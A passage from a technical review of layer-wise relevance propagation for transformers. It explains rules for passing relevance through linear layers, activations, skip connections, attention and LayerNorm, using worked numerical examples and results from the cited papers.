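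Sharing the bias's part equally among the inputs, which Bach and colleagues allow, restores the total, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that it can give relevance to an input whose value is zero. Suppose that input is zero because contributions of 1 and −1 cancelled in the layer below, and it gets 0.25 from the bias. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the layer below turns this into relevances of 250,000 and −250,000. The plain ε-rule avoids this problem because it gives no relevance to an input of zero.

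Leaving the bias out of the denominator can instead flip the signs of the inputs' relevance. With a bias of −2, the example neuron's output is −0.5. If its relevance is also −0.5, the full rule assigns the inputs relevances of 2 and −0.5. Dividing by 1.5, the sum without the bias, gives −0.67 and 0.17, so the input that raised the neuron's value appears to have lowered it.

### The identity rule for activations

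An element-wise activation such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the relevance back to the input unchanged. Bach and colleagues note that once the relevance of the activation's output is fixed, the shape of the activation has no effect on how that relevance is split below it. The rule also doesn't require the activation to have a gradient.

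The activation's shape still matters for stability, because the linear layer below divides by the activation's input z, not its output f(z). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that using the ε-rule and the identity rule together is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the slope f′(z) replaced by the ratio f(z)/z, then multiplying by the input. For ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z.

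For a sigmoid, the slope and the ratio of output to input can be very different. At z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP maps for handwritten-digit networks with sigmoid or softplus activations concentrated on a few pixels and were not meaningful, and they suspected that this ratio was the cause. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, is safer because its output is zero when its input is zero, and its ratio approaches 0.5 there.

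### Gradient×Input as a relevance rule

Gradient×Input scores an input by its value times the gradient of the logit with respect to it. The same formula can score the neurons of any layer, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, use this to rewrite it as a relevance rule. Let a layer turn inputs xᵢ into outputs yⱼ, and let f be the logit. The scores on the two sides are

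R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ and R(yⱼ) = yⱼ · ∂f/∂yⱼ

The chain rule gives ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂yⱼ). Replacing ∂f/∂yⱼ by R(yⱼ)/yⱼ and multiplying by xᵢ gives

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

In a linear layer, ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is the weight wᵢⱼ, so this rule is the ε-rule with ε = 0. Both methods therefore give the same heatmap for a network of linear layers and ReLUs.

A small network confirms that the propagated relevances equal the gradients times the inputs. The inputs are again 2 and 1. The first hidden neuron is the example neuron, with output 1.5, and the second has weights of 0.5 and 1, with output 2. Both outputs pass through a ReLU unchanged, and the logit is twice the first minus the second, which is 1. The hidden relevances are therefore 3 and −2. The first neuron passes 4 and −1 to the inputs, and the second passes −1 and −1, so the inputs' total relevances are 3 and −2. The gradients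 of the logit with respect to the inputs are 1.5 and −2, and multiplying them by the inputs also gives 3 and −2.

The rewritten formula also makes it possible to test each layer separately by checking whether the R(xᵢ) and the R(yⱼ) have the same sum. If every layer conserves relevance, so does the whole network. Gradient×Input does not conserve relevance through a GELU. It turns a relevance of 1 into 1.29 at z = 1 and into −0.53 at z = −1. The identity rule keeps it at 1 in both cases. Ali and colleagues applied the test to transformers and found larger violations of conservation in attention heads and LayerNorm.

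To obtain the identity rule with ordinary Gradient×Input, Arras and colleagues write the activation f(z) as z multiplied by the ratio f(z)/z and hold the ratio constant during the backward pass. This does not change the prediction. With this method, the linear layers need no explicit division and therefore no ε.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Layers that are neither linear nor element-wise need another way to find contributions. Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each small part of the network with a linear function at a chosen reference point. In Achtibat and colleagues' version, an input's contribution is its value times the slope at that point. The remaining terms, including the approximation error, act as a bias.

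For a linear layer the slope is the same everywhere, and the result is the ε-rule. For a curved function the reference point decides the answer. Take f(x) = x² at x = 3, where the output is 9:

| Reference point | Slope | Input's contribution | Left over as bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 | −9 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The first row is Gradient×Input, which assigns the input relevance equal to twice the output. The second rule conserves total relevance when there is no bias, and the third assigns the input zero relevance. The method supplies a family of rules but does not justify the choice of reference point.

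For each neuron, Montavon and colleagues choose a point where its value is zero and measure the input's distance from that point. For ReLU neurons with non-negative inputs, one such choice leads to the rule that splits relevance among positive contributions only. They compared this approach with a single expansion of the whole network, using a one-layer detector for handwritten digits. The neuron-by-neuron method kept the total relevance, while the single expansion lost a large fraction of it. But every method put most of its relevance on the correct digit, even one based on squared gradients that conserves nothing, so conservation was not what located the digit.

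### Skip connections

At a skip connection, the sum of a block's input u and its output v is a linear operation with both weights equal to 1, so the relevance R of each entry of the sum splits in proportion to the two summands:

Rᵤ = u/(u + v) · R and Rᵥ = v/(u + v) · R

The two parts always sum to R. If u and v are both positive, each part also lies between 0 and R. In a transformer, u and v often have opposite signs, and Chefer and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that the parts can then be much larger than R in magnitude. If u = e⁵ ≈ 148.4 and v = 1 − e⁵ ≈ −147.4, their sum is 1, and an output relevance of 1 becomes 148.4 on the skip path and −147.4 on the block. If the same split happens one layer further down, the skip path's 148.4 becomes about 22,000 and −21,900.

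*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) expresses conservation as a condition on a matrix, which helps to explain the growth. Each column holds the fractions of relevance that one neuron passes to its inputs, and these must sum to 1. Because fractions can be negative, a column can contain 148.4 and −147.4, and the entries in a product of such matrices have no upper limit. The rows of attention rollout also sum to 1, but their entries are never negative, so no entry can exceed 1 however many layers are multiplied.

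The large numbers describe the addition accurately, since the skip path supplied 148.4 and the block took away 147.4. If both trace back to the same token, they may cancel again at the input, but the cancellation has to be nearly exact. If biases absorb just 1% of the block's share on the way down, the token ends up with about 2.5 instead of 1.

Chefer and colleagues respond by rescaling the two totals. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024), which covers a convolutional network with skip connections, instead splits relevance by absolute size. In the example, this gives 0.502 to the skip path and 0.498 to the block. The relevance scores can't explode, but the block now seems to support an output that it almost cancelled, which is the same flaw as in Bach and colleagues' counterexample.

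In practice the trade may be worthwhile. Otsuki and colleagues scored heatmaps on 1,000 ImageNet images by how fast the class probability rose when they added the top-ranked pixels to a blank image, minus how slowly it fell when they removed them. Splitting relevance by absolute size scored 0.545, splitting it equally scored 0.517, and sending all of it through the block wherever the skip path leaves its input unchanged scored 0.510. A final step that rounds each heatmap to eight levels had a much larger effect than the choice of split. Without it, the last variant fell from 0.510 to 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM's 0.371. The experiments covered only ResNet-50, so they don't show which split is best for a transformer.

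## First attempts to pass relevance through attention

The rules for linear layers rely on weights that stay the same for every input, but in attention, where O = AV, the model computes both the attention map A and the value matrix V from the input tokens. Ali and colleagues point out that a token therefore affects the output in two ways. Its vector enters the average directly, and it also helps set the weights of that average. A relevance rule has to divide the credit between these two effects, but the most obvious rule gives full credit to each.

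### Why a product doubles the relevance

Multiplying an attention weight of 0.5 by a value of 4 gives an output of 2, which in this example also has a relevance of 2. When the ε-rule is used to score the weight, the value is held fixed, so the weight is the only input and gets the full relevance of 2. When the rule is used to score the value, the weight is held fixed, and the value also gets 2. The total relevance has grown from 2 to 4. Each score makes sense by itself, since setting either factor to zero would make the output zero. A linear layer avoids the problem because its weights are model parameters and need no relevance.

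The same happens with full matrices. With ε = 0, the two rules are

R(Aᵢⱼ) = Σₚ (AᵢⱼVⱼₚ / Oᵢₚ) · Rᵢₚ

R(Vⱼₚ) = Σᵢ (AᵢⱼVⱼₚ / Oᵢₚ) · Rᵢₚ

where token i attends to token j, p is a coordinate of the value vectors and Rᵢₚ is the relevance of the output Oᵢₚ. Since Oᵢₚ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼVⱼₚ, the fractions for each output entry sum to 1 over j. Adding up R(Aᵢⱼ) over all i and j therefore gives ΣRᵢₚ, the full relevance of the output. Adding up R(Vⱼₚ) over all j and p involves the same terms in a different order and gives the same total. Together, the two factors receive exactly twice the relevance that came in.

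Chefer and colleagues proved this in their 2020 paper. Achtibat and colleagues extended the proof to the rule that splits relevance among positive contributions only, and to a small positive ε, which only multiplies each term by O/(O + ε).

Attention contains a second product, QKᵀ, which doubles the attention weights' share again. If the softmax passes on all the relevance it receives, the query and the key in the example each get 2, and with the value's 2 the total is 6. If every layer also sends half of its relevance along the skip connection and half into attention, one layer turns a relevance of 1 into 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2, and 12 layers turn it into 4,096. Multiplying all relevance by the same factor would not change the heatmap, but here relevance keeps its size on the skip path and triples in each attention block. Tokens whose information passed through more attention blocks therefore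 move up the ranking.

### LRP in translation models

Researchers applied LRP to models with attention before they applied it to transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) used it on a Chinese-to-English translation model built from recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The model used attention to draw on the source sentence as it translated. They traced relevance from any internal vector back to the source words and the English words already produced.

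Ding and colleagues split the relevance of an element-wise product between its two factors in proportion to their values. With factors of 0.5 and 4, a relevance of 2 is split into 0.22 and 1.78. This conserves the total, but the split depends on how the factors are scaled. Factors of 1 and 2 give the same product, but their shares would be 0.67 and 1.33. Ding and colleagues' paper gives no separate rule for the attention-weighted sum. Achtibat and colleagues assume that it uses the ordinary rule for linear layers there, which would double the total.

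The evidence consists of individual translations. In one, the model ended a sentence too early and left out the Chinese word for the lower house of a parliament. The attention weights correctly pointed to the missing word, but by relevance, the source's end-of-sentence marker contributed more to the vector that attention produced. Such cases show that relevance and attention can disagree, but they don't show which better predicts what the model would do if a word were removed.

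Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, applied these rules to a transformer that translates from English. To find which of the encoder's 48 attention heads matter, they stopped the relevance pass at the encoder layer of interest, before it reached the input tokens. This gives one score per head instead of a heatmap. A head's score is the summed relevance of its output neurons, divided by the total for its layer and averaged over many predictions. The division removes any factor common to a whole layer, so doubling does less harm here than in a heatmap.

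A few heads in each layer received far more relevance than the rest. Most of them attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation such as verb to subject, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A separate experiment supports this ranking. It used training, rather than relevance, to choose which heads to switch off. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 0.15 points, and the heads with recognisable roles were removed last.

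*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) was the first of these studies to propagate relevance through a transformer to its tokens. Voita et al. split relevance among positive contributions only, because heatmaps that also used negative ones did not look reasonable to them. For the softmax, LayerNorm and skip connections, they used a linear approximation and divided its constant term equally among the inputs. Like sharing biases, this division can give relevance to an input whose value is zero.

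They asked how much each new word depends on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer. It also dropped sharply when they replaced the beginning of the translation with unrelated text, even a single token. This fits the tendency of translation models to produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

These shares are calculated on the assumption that total relevance is conserved. If the attention products double it, as Achtibat and colleagues conclude from the rule used, the absolute shares are doubtful. The source's share may be too high, because relevance that reaches the source passes through the encoder's attention as well as the decoder's. Comparisons between different beginnings of the same translation should be less affected.

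### Transformer Attribution step by step

Chefer and colleagues designed Transformer Attribution to keep total relevance constant between layers and to make the heatmap depend on the class. The method propagates relevance from the output back through every block. It then combines the relevance of the attention weights with their gradients and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

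The pass starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others, so the scores are fractions of 1, not of the logit. In a linear layer, only positive contributions receive relevance. An older form of this rule keeps only positive inputs and positive weights, which works after a ReLU. But GELU can output negative numbers, and the older form would miss the +2 contributed by an input of −2 with a weight of −1. Transformer Attribution therefore uses the sign of each input-weight product.

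At a skip connection or a matrix product, each side receives relevance equal to its value times its gradient, scaled by the relevance of the output. This gives the proportional split for a sum and the double-counting rule for a product. Negative scores can reappear here. A normalisation step then rescales the two sides so their totals add up to the incoming relevance. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the method passes relevance unchanged through the softmax and through the division in LayerNorm.

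Each attention weight now has a relevance. With R_A for the matrix of these scores in one head, each layer computes

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺

This method differs from the later gradient-weighted rollout only in using R_A in place of A. Both use the same clipping, average over heads, added identity and product over layers, and both take the [CLS] row of the final matrix as the heatmap.

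The gradient was added because relevance alone barely distinguished the classes. Chefer and colleagues found that ordinary LRP produced nearly the same map for every class. Partial LRP, which stops at the last attention map, had the same deletion scores to two decimal places for the predicted class and the true class.

The earlier two-patch example shows what the multiplication does. The model has one head and one layer, and its skip path contributes nothing to the "cat" logit. [CLS] gives each patch a weight of 0.5, and the patches contribute 2 and −1 to the logit, which is therefore 1.

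| Step | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the "cat" logit | 2 | −1 |
| Relevance of the attention weight | 2 | −1 |
| After normalisation | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gradient of the logit | 4 | −2 |
| Relevance × gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Attention × gradient, for comparison | 2 | −1 |

The second patch lowers the "cat" logit but gets a positive score because its relevance and gradient are both negative, so clipping cannot remove it. Gradient-weighted rollout would give this patch a score of zero.

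The final scores, 4 and 1, are the squares of the contributions. Achtibat and colleagues object on this basis that the method approximates a mean of squared relevance, which is no longer a share of the output. The gradient enters the score twice, once as an explicit factor and once through the relevance. When the layers above attention are linear and pass relevance on proportionally, the score is the squared contribution divided by the attention weight, up to a common factor.

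For positive contributions with equal weights, squaring exaggerates differences but keeps the order. With unequal weights it can change the order. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 4. Their contributions are 0.5 and 0.4, but Transformer Attribution scores them 0.28 and 0.89, so the patch that contributes less ranks first.

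### Normalising the two branches

Let Sᵤ and Sᵥ be the total relevance of the two sides, or branches, of a sum or product, and let S be the relevance that came in. The normalisation replaces each score Rᵤ on the first side with

Rᵤ · |Sᵤ| / (|Sᵤ| + |Sᵥ|) · S / Sᵤ

and treats the other side in the same way. Each branch now has a share of S in proportion to the absolute size of its total. If S is positive, both shares lie between 0 and S.

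In a matrix product, both totals equal S, so the formula halves every score. In the first example, the scores of the attention weight and the value each drop from 2 to 1, and the total returns to 2. Achtibat and colleagues object that this normalisation restores conservation afterwards instead of deriving it from the operation, as deep Taylor decomposition would. For a product, the two approaches differ only in their justification, since their own derivation also gives each factor half.

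The objection matters more at skip connections. In the earlier example of cancelling terms, the skip path had a relevance of 148.4 and the block had −147.4. The normalisation turns these into about 0.502 and 0.498, the same result as splitting by absolute size, so the block again appears to support a class it opposed.

Every score inside the block also changes sign. Suppose the −147.4 consists of 10 from one neuron and −157.4 from another. The formula multiplies both by about −0.0034, which gives −0.03 and 0.53. The neuron that supported the class now counts against it, and the neuron that opposed the class gets more than half of the total relevance.

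The normalisation also doesn't always prevent large numbers, because it uses only the branch totals. Suppose the sum has two entries, each with a relevance of 1. In one entry, the skip path gets 148.4 and the block gets −147.4; in the other, these values are swapped. Each branch then totals 1 and the incoming relevance is 2, so the formula leaves all four numbers unchanged. Chefer and colleagues illustrate the instability with an example in which the same branch gets the large positive value in every entry, and there rescaling the totals works.

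Passing relevance unchanged through the softmax adds another source of instability. For example, a raw attention score of 0.01 might be the sum of two query-key terms, 1 and −0.99. If the attention weight has a relevance of 0.2, the raw score receives all of it. The product rule then divides this relevance by 0.01 and multiplies it by each term, so the query entries get 20 and −19.8. Normalisation only halves these values. Achtibat and colleagues later measured such a blow-up in a language model. They left the LRP rules of Transformer Attribution and of the 2020 translation study out of their comparisons because early runs were numerically unstable.

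### What the ablation shows

Chefer and colleagues justify the method by its results. They call their approach mechanistic and argue that methods with a clear theory rest on specific assumptions and often do no better on real data. To evaluate the parts of the method, they rely mainly on an ablation that removes one part at a time.

They tested a base-size ViT on 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object masks. They thresholded each heatmap at its mean value to get a predicted mask, and measured its overlap with the hand-drawn mask using mean intersection over union (mIoU). They also ran the deletion test on the ImageNet validation set.

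| Variant | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.95 | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Attention weight in place of its gradient | 59.88 | 52.88 | 18.23 |
| Only the block nearest the output | 59.93 | 52.43 | 18.01 |
| Only a block near the input | 39.06 | 37.42 | 27.33 |

Multiplying the layers together adds only about two points of mIoU to what the last block achieves alone, and it raises the area between the curves in the deletion test from 34.4 to 37.1. Most of the performance therefore comes from how the method scores the links in a single block. Partial LRP, which uses relevance from the last block without the gradient, reached an mIoU of 57.94, and raw attention from that block reached 46.37. Plain rollout, which uses every layer, reached 55.42.

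A map from the last block alone assumes that the vector at each position still represents the patch that started there. The map's good result suggests this is roughly true in this ViT, at least for locating an object. The assumption may not hold in language models, where tokens can mix more thoroughly.

The [CLS] row of an early block covers only what [CLS] draws from the patches at that point. It leaves out information that moves between patches there and reaches [CLS] later, so the poor result near the input does not show that early layers are unimportant. Removing an early block from the full product would be a better test of its importance.

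The ablation may also explain why the method works despite its unstable rules. The relevance of the last block's attention weights has not passed through any softmax or query-key product, so errors from those steps affect only the lower blocks, which add little to the result.

The ablation has no variant without the normalisation, so it cannot show whether normalising improves the heatmap. Ordinary LRP without the normalisation scored an mIoU of only 32.89, but it also lacked the gradients and the product over layers. The ablation also has no variant that keeps the gradient but replaces the relevance with the plain attention weight, which would show whether the relevance pass is needed.

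### Removing the relevance term

Chefer and colleagues made the second comparison themselves a few months later, when they introduced gradient-weighted rollout. On the same ViT, the area between the deletion curves for the predicted class was 37.1 with relevance and 37.3 without. For the true class, it was 39.0 with relevance and just under 39.0 without. The relevance term also had not helped on LXMERT, the model for images and text.

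Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is harder to implement than gradient-weighted rollout. Rollout needs only a few hooks to read the attention maps and their gradients, while LRP needs its own version of every layer. Chefer and colleagues therefore recommended leaving LRP out.

Their results leave little reason to prefer Transformer Attribution to the simpler method, but they do not settle the objections to the relevance term. The deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect squaring that leaves the order unchanged, and an average over thousands of images can hide cases in which a patch changes sign. The results also do not show that LRP in general adds nothing, because the relevance they removed came from rules that can reverse its sign.

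*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) later kept the relevance term anyway. It uses the same positive-contribution rule, a similar normalisation and the same product of gradient and relevance, but passes relevance through only some attention heads. It selects heads by the roles described in the 2019 translation study. A head qualifies if its largest weight falls on one relative position more than 80% of the time, or if it finds a grammatical relation clearly more often than a guess based on word position would.

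Song and colleagues compared this method with eight others on five text classification and two question answering datasets. They report that it beat earlier methods by more than 3.56% on measures of how far the model's confidence falls without the top-ranked tokens, and by 33.02% on precision among the 20 highest-ranked tokens in question answering. The filter selects heads by what they attend to rather than how much they add to the logit, so the heatmap can miss a head with no recognisable role even when the prediction depends on it.

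## Holding attention weights and normalisation constant

Transformer Attribution lets relevance flow into the attention weights and then rescales the totals. Ali and colleagues' method, conservative propagation (CP-LRP), treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so they receive no relevance. It also holds constant the factor by which LayerNorm rescales a vector. Ali and colleagues chose these two quantities after working out where plain Gradient×Input fails to conserve relevance in a transformer.

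### The surplus from an attention head

In an attention head, the relevance that Gradient×Input assigns to the values already sums to the relevance of the head's output. Any relevance it assigns to the attention weights is therefore added to that total, and can be positive or negative.

Let sᵢⱼ be the raw attention score that token i gives token j before the softmax, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the logit y with respect to the head's output oᵢ. Raising sᵢⱼ moves weight towards token j and away from the rest of the row, so

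∂y/∂sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − oᵢ) · gᵢ

Multiplying this by sᵢⱼ and summing over j gives the covariance between scores and values, with the attention weights as probabilities, times gᵢ. Each score is a product of a query and a key, and Gradient×Input gives the full amount to both. The first of Ali and colleagues' two propositions is therefore

relevance of inputs = relevance of outputs + 2 Σᵢ Covᵢ(s, v) · gᵢ

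They state the result for scores and token vectors with a mean of zero. The general formula in their appendix reduces to the same covariance, so the result doesn't depend on that assumption.

The earlier row has scores of 0.405 and 0 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the values are 5 and 0 and the gradient is 1, the output is 3. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.405 × 5 = 0.49, and the inputs receive 3.97, about a third more than the head's output relevance. If the values are 0 and 5, the output is 2 and the inputs receive 1.03, about half the head's output relevance. This gap between output and input relevance disappears when all scores are equal or when one token takes all the weight, but Ali and colleagues expect some covariance in general because scores and values depend on the same token vectors.

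### The collapse in LayerNorm

In practice, LayerNorm divides by √(Var + ε) instead of the exact standard deviation. This ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the ε-rule. Leaving aside the learned weights, the second proposition is

ΣR(xᵢ) = ε/(ε + Var) · ΣR(yᵢ)

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the relevance remains. The sum of Gradient×Input over a vector measures how fast the logit changes as the whole vector is scaled up, and LayerNorm divides that scaling out. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The same argument applies to it, with the mean square in place of the variance.

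The individual scores can be large because they can cancel each other out. In this example, the vector has mean 0 and variance 1, so LayerNorm leaves it almost unchanged, and the logit is 3y₁ + y₄.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Relevance of output | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Relevance of input, Gradient×Input | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
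| Relevance of input, scale held constant | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

### Main path and side branch

The effect on a heatmap depends on where the normalisation sits. In a post-norm model such as BERT, LayerNorm comes after the residual addition, so all relevance has to pass through it. Twelve layers contain 24 LayerNorms, which would shrink the total relevance by a factor of 10¹⁴⁴ if nothing else changed it. In practice, the attention surpluses, biases and activations in between add their own amounts, and the sum of the heatmap reflects what remains of those amounts instead of the logit.

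The collapse also distorts the split at the skip connection. If the total relevance of a sum is almost zero, its two parts must get almost equal and opposite relevance. Suppose the vector in the table is the sum of a skip path (1, 0, 0, −1) and a block output (0, 1, −1, 0). Gradient×Input gives the skip path 1 and the block −1. With the scale held constant, they get 2 and 0, which is what each adds to the logit at the current scale.

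In a pre-norm model, LayerNorm is on the side branch, at the entrance to each block. If the skip path carries a relevance of 2 and the block carries 1, the block's relevance shrinks to a millionth while the skip path's stays at 2. Relevance can reach other tokens only through attention, so this removes the information that a heatmap is supposed to trace. In a one-layer pre-norm classifier, every patch would score almost zero.

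With more layers, the patches do get scores, but the scores are misleading. By the upper layers, a patch's vector is its original embedding plus what the lower blocks have added. The relevance that an upper attention block sends to this vector sums to about zero, so if the lower blocks' additions receive 5, the embedding gets −5. The 5 is then lost in the lower blocks' LayerNorms, and only the −5 reaches the heatmap. ViT also normalises the final [CLS] state before the classification head, which puts one LayerNorm on the main path.

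### The two rules

With the attention weights constant, a head is a linear layer whose weights happen to be Aᵢⱼ. The attention rule is then the ε-rule with ε = 0, applied to the values alone:

R(Vⱼₚ) = Σᵢ (AᵢⱼVⱼₚ / Oᵢₚ) · Rᵢₚ and R(Aᵢⱼ) = 0

This rule is one of the two that together doubled the relevance. Used alone, it passes the total through once. In the example with an output of 3, the two values get 3 and 0. In the earlier two-patch example, they get 2 and −1. Gradient-weighted rollout starts from the same two products but sets the negative one to zero, while CP-LRP keeps it and carries both down through the rest of the network. Arras and colleagues point out that the rule was already in use for recurrent networks under the name "signal-take-all". When a gate multiplies a signal, the signal gets all the relevance.

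LayerNorm becomes linear in the same way once its scale factor is constant, since only the subtraction of the mean is left. For a vector with N entries and mean x̄, the LayerNorm rule is

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / (xⱼ − x̄) · R(yⱼ)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The scale factor cancels. RMSNorm has no mean to subtract, so each entry simply keeps its relevance. LayerNorm's learned shift acts as a bias and absorbs a share, as in any linear layer. Neither rule needs a program of its own, because Gradient×Input produces both once the code marks the two factors as constants.

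The LayerNorm rule holds the scale constant, though, so it counts what a vector contributes at the current scale but ignores how that vector shrinks the other contributions. In the example of the skip path and the block, the block gets a relevance of 0. Removing it would lower the variance from 1 to 0.5, and LayerNorm would then enlarge what remains and raise the logit from 2 to 2.83. Gradient×Input's −1 for the block is closer to this effect than 0 is. The constant scale does better for the skip path, since removing that path lowers the logit by 2 and Gradient×Input gave it only 1.

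### A derivation from a Taylor expansion

Ali and colleagues introduced the constant scale as an ad hoc remedy. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it from deep Taylor decomposition, where the rule depends on the choice of reference point. They write the normalisation as xⱼ/g(x), where g is the standard deviation or the root mean square. Expanding at the actual input reproduces the collapse, because the bias term receives nearly all the relevance. At a reference point of zero, each output depends to first order only on its own input entry, because that entry is a factor of the output. That entry therefore gets all the output's relevance once the bias term is dropped or assigned to it.

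The result is stable because an entry of zero gives an output of zero and so has no relevance to pass on. However, the expansion approximates the function poorly. The slope at zero is 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, so an entry of 1 in a vector with a variance of 1 would contribute 1,000, with a bias term of −999. The derivation places the rule within an established framework, but the case for using it has to come from experiments.

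### Conservation and ranking in practice

Ali and colleagues first checked whether the relevance scores sum to the model's output. They used a text transformer trained on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and a two-layer graph transformer trained on MNIST, whose handwritten digits they divided into small regions. For each example, they plotted the output score against the summed relevance of the input vectors. The points lay close to the diagonal with both rules, but not with Gradient×Input. On MNIST, the Gradient×Input sum was almost anticorrelated with the output.

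They attribute the remaining deviations to biases. The activation functions may also contribute, because this version of CP-LRP used the ordinary gradient for them instead of the identity rule. According to Arras and colleagues, a 2023 study was the first to apply LRP rules to the whole transformer.

A second experiment tested the ranking with an activation task, which reverses the deletion test. Every token starts as an "unknown" marker, and the original tokens are restored one at a time, most relevant first. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as tokens are restored. Suppose this probability is 0.5 for a three-word review with no words restored, and 0.9 once "dull" is restored. Restoring "dull" first gives 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.8, while restoring it last gives a mean of 0.6. Even a bad ranking scores well above zero, so scores should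 be compared with the random baseline.

| Area under the activation curve (higher is better) | SST-2 | IMDB film reviews | Emotion in tweets | BACE molecules | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
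| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Most of the gain comes from the LayerNorm rule. Across the paper's nine datasets, the average score rises from 0.728 for Gradient×Input to 0.737 with the attention rule, 0.777 with the LayerNorm rule and 0.783 with both. On IMDB and BACE, the attention rule alone does slightly worse than Gradient×Input.

The attention rule looks more useful in a pruning task, which removes the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures the squared change in the logits. On SST-2, the area under the resulting error curve (lower is better) was 2.10 for Gradient×Input, 2.02 with the attention rule, 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule and 1.56 with both. Adding the attention rule to the LayerNorm rule improved both tasks on all nine datasets, though often by very little.

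On MNIST, Gradient×Input failed the conservation check badly, yet its ranking scored 0.942, against 0.948 for the method that passed. A method can therefore rank regions nearly correctly even when their scores don't add up to the logit. Conservation matters more when interpreting a score as a share of the logit.

Research on the internal workings of language models also supports the LayerNorm rule. Activation patching, a method used in this research, replaces one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. A version that takes less compute estimates that effect from gradients. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradients with LRP coefficients, using both of Ali and colleagues' rules and the identity rule for activation functions. They tested this on 100 prompt pairs in which the model had to name the person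 who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 using gradients and 0.956 using LRP coefficients.

Jafari and colleagues did not test the rules one at a time, so LayerNorm's contribution is uncertain. However, they cite an earlier analysis that identified LayerNorm and large activations as main reasons why gradient estimates fail on the vectors carried by skip connections. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and they suggest that a more careful choice of attention rule might help. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still treats both the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants in its version of the method.

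### What was copied and why it was selected

Because the attention weights get no relevance, neither do the queries and keys that produced them. A CP-LRP heatmap shows which content a head copied, but not why the head selected it. In the prompt "The cube is red and the ball is blue. The colour of the ball is", a head at the last position might find "blue" because its query contains information about the word "ball". CP-LRP assigns relevance to "blue" for the content the head copied, but none to the second "ball" for its role in the selection. Replacing the second "ball" with "cube" would change the answer to "red", so the prediction depends on that word. The word can still get relevance if another head copies its content. Rollout has the same limitation because it also takes the attention weights as given.

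Achtibat and colleagues object that holding the attention weights constant makes the heatmap less faithful and rules out any analysis of the query and key layers. Their method, AttnLRP, passes relevance through the softmax instead.

Still, stability is one good reason to accept the loss. When Achtibat and colleagues passed relevance unchanged through the softmax of a Llama 2 model, or divided the softmax's bias term equally, the scores for one prompt reached about 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise. With CP-LRP, the scores for the same prompt stayed between −4 and 4. They also recommend CP-LRP's treatment of the softmax for standard vision transformers when efficiency matters, because the difference in fidelity there is minimal.

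Many questions are also about content. Ali and colleagues used CP-LRP to look for gender bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier by explaining the difference between its positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards negative. The value path can show what a name contributes, although swapping the names would test for bias more directly.

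Leaving out queries and keys does not always make the heatmap worse. Arras and colleagues measured how well different methods pick out the subject of a sentence when a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Holding attention weights constant worked better than AttnLRP on both GPT-2 models they tested, but worse on BERT and Llama 3. They could not explain the difference, since the architectures share most of their components.

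## Passing relevance through the softmax to queries and keys

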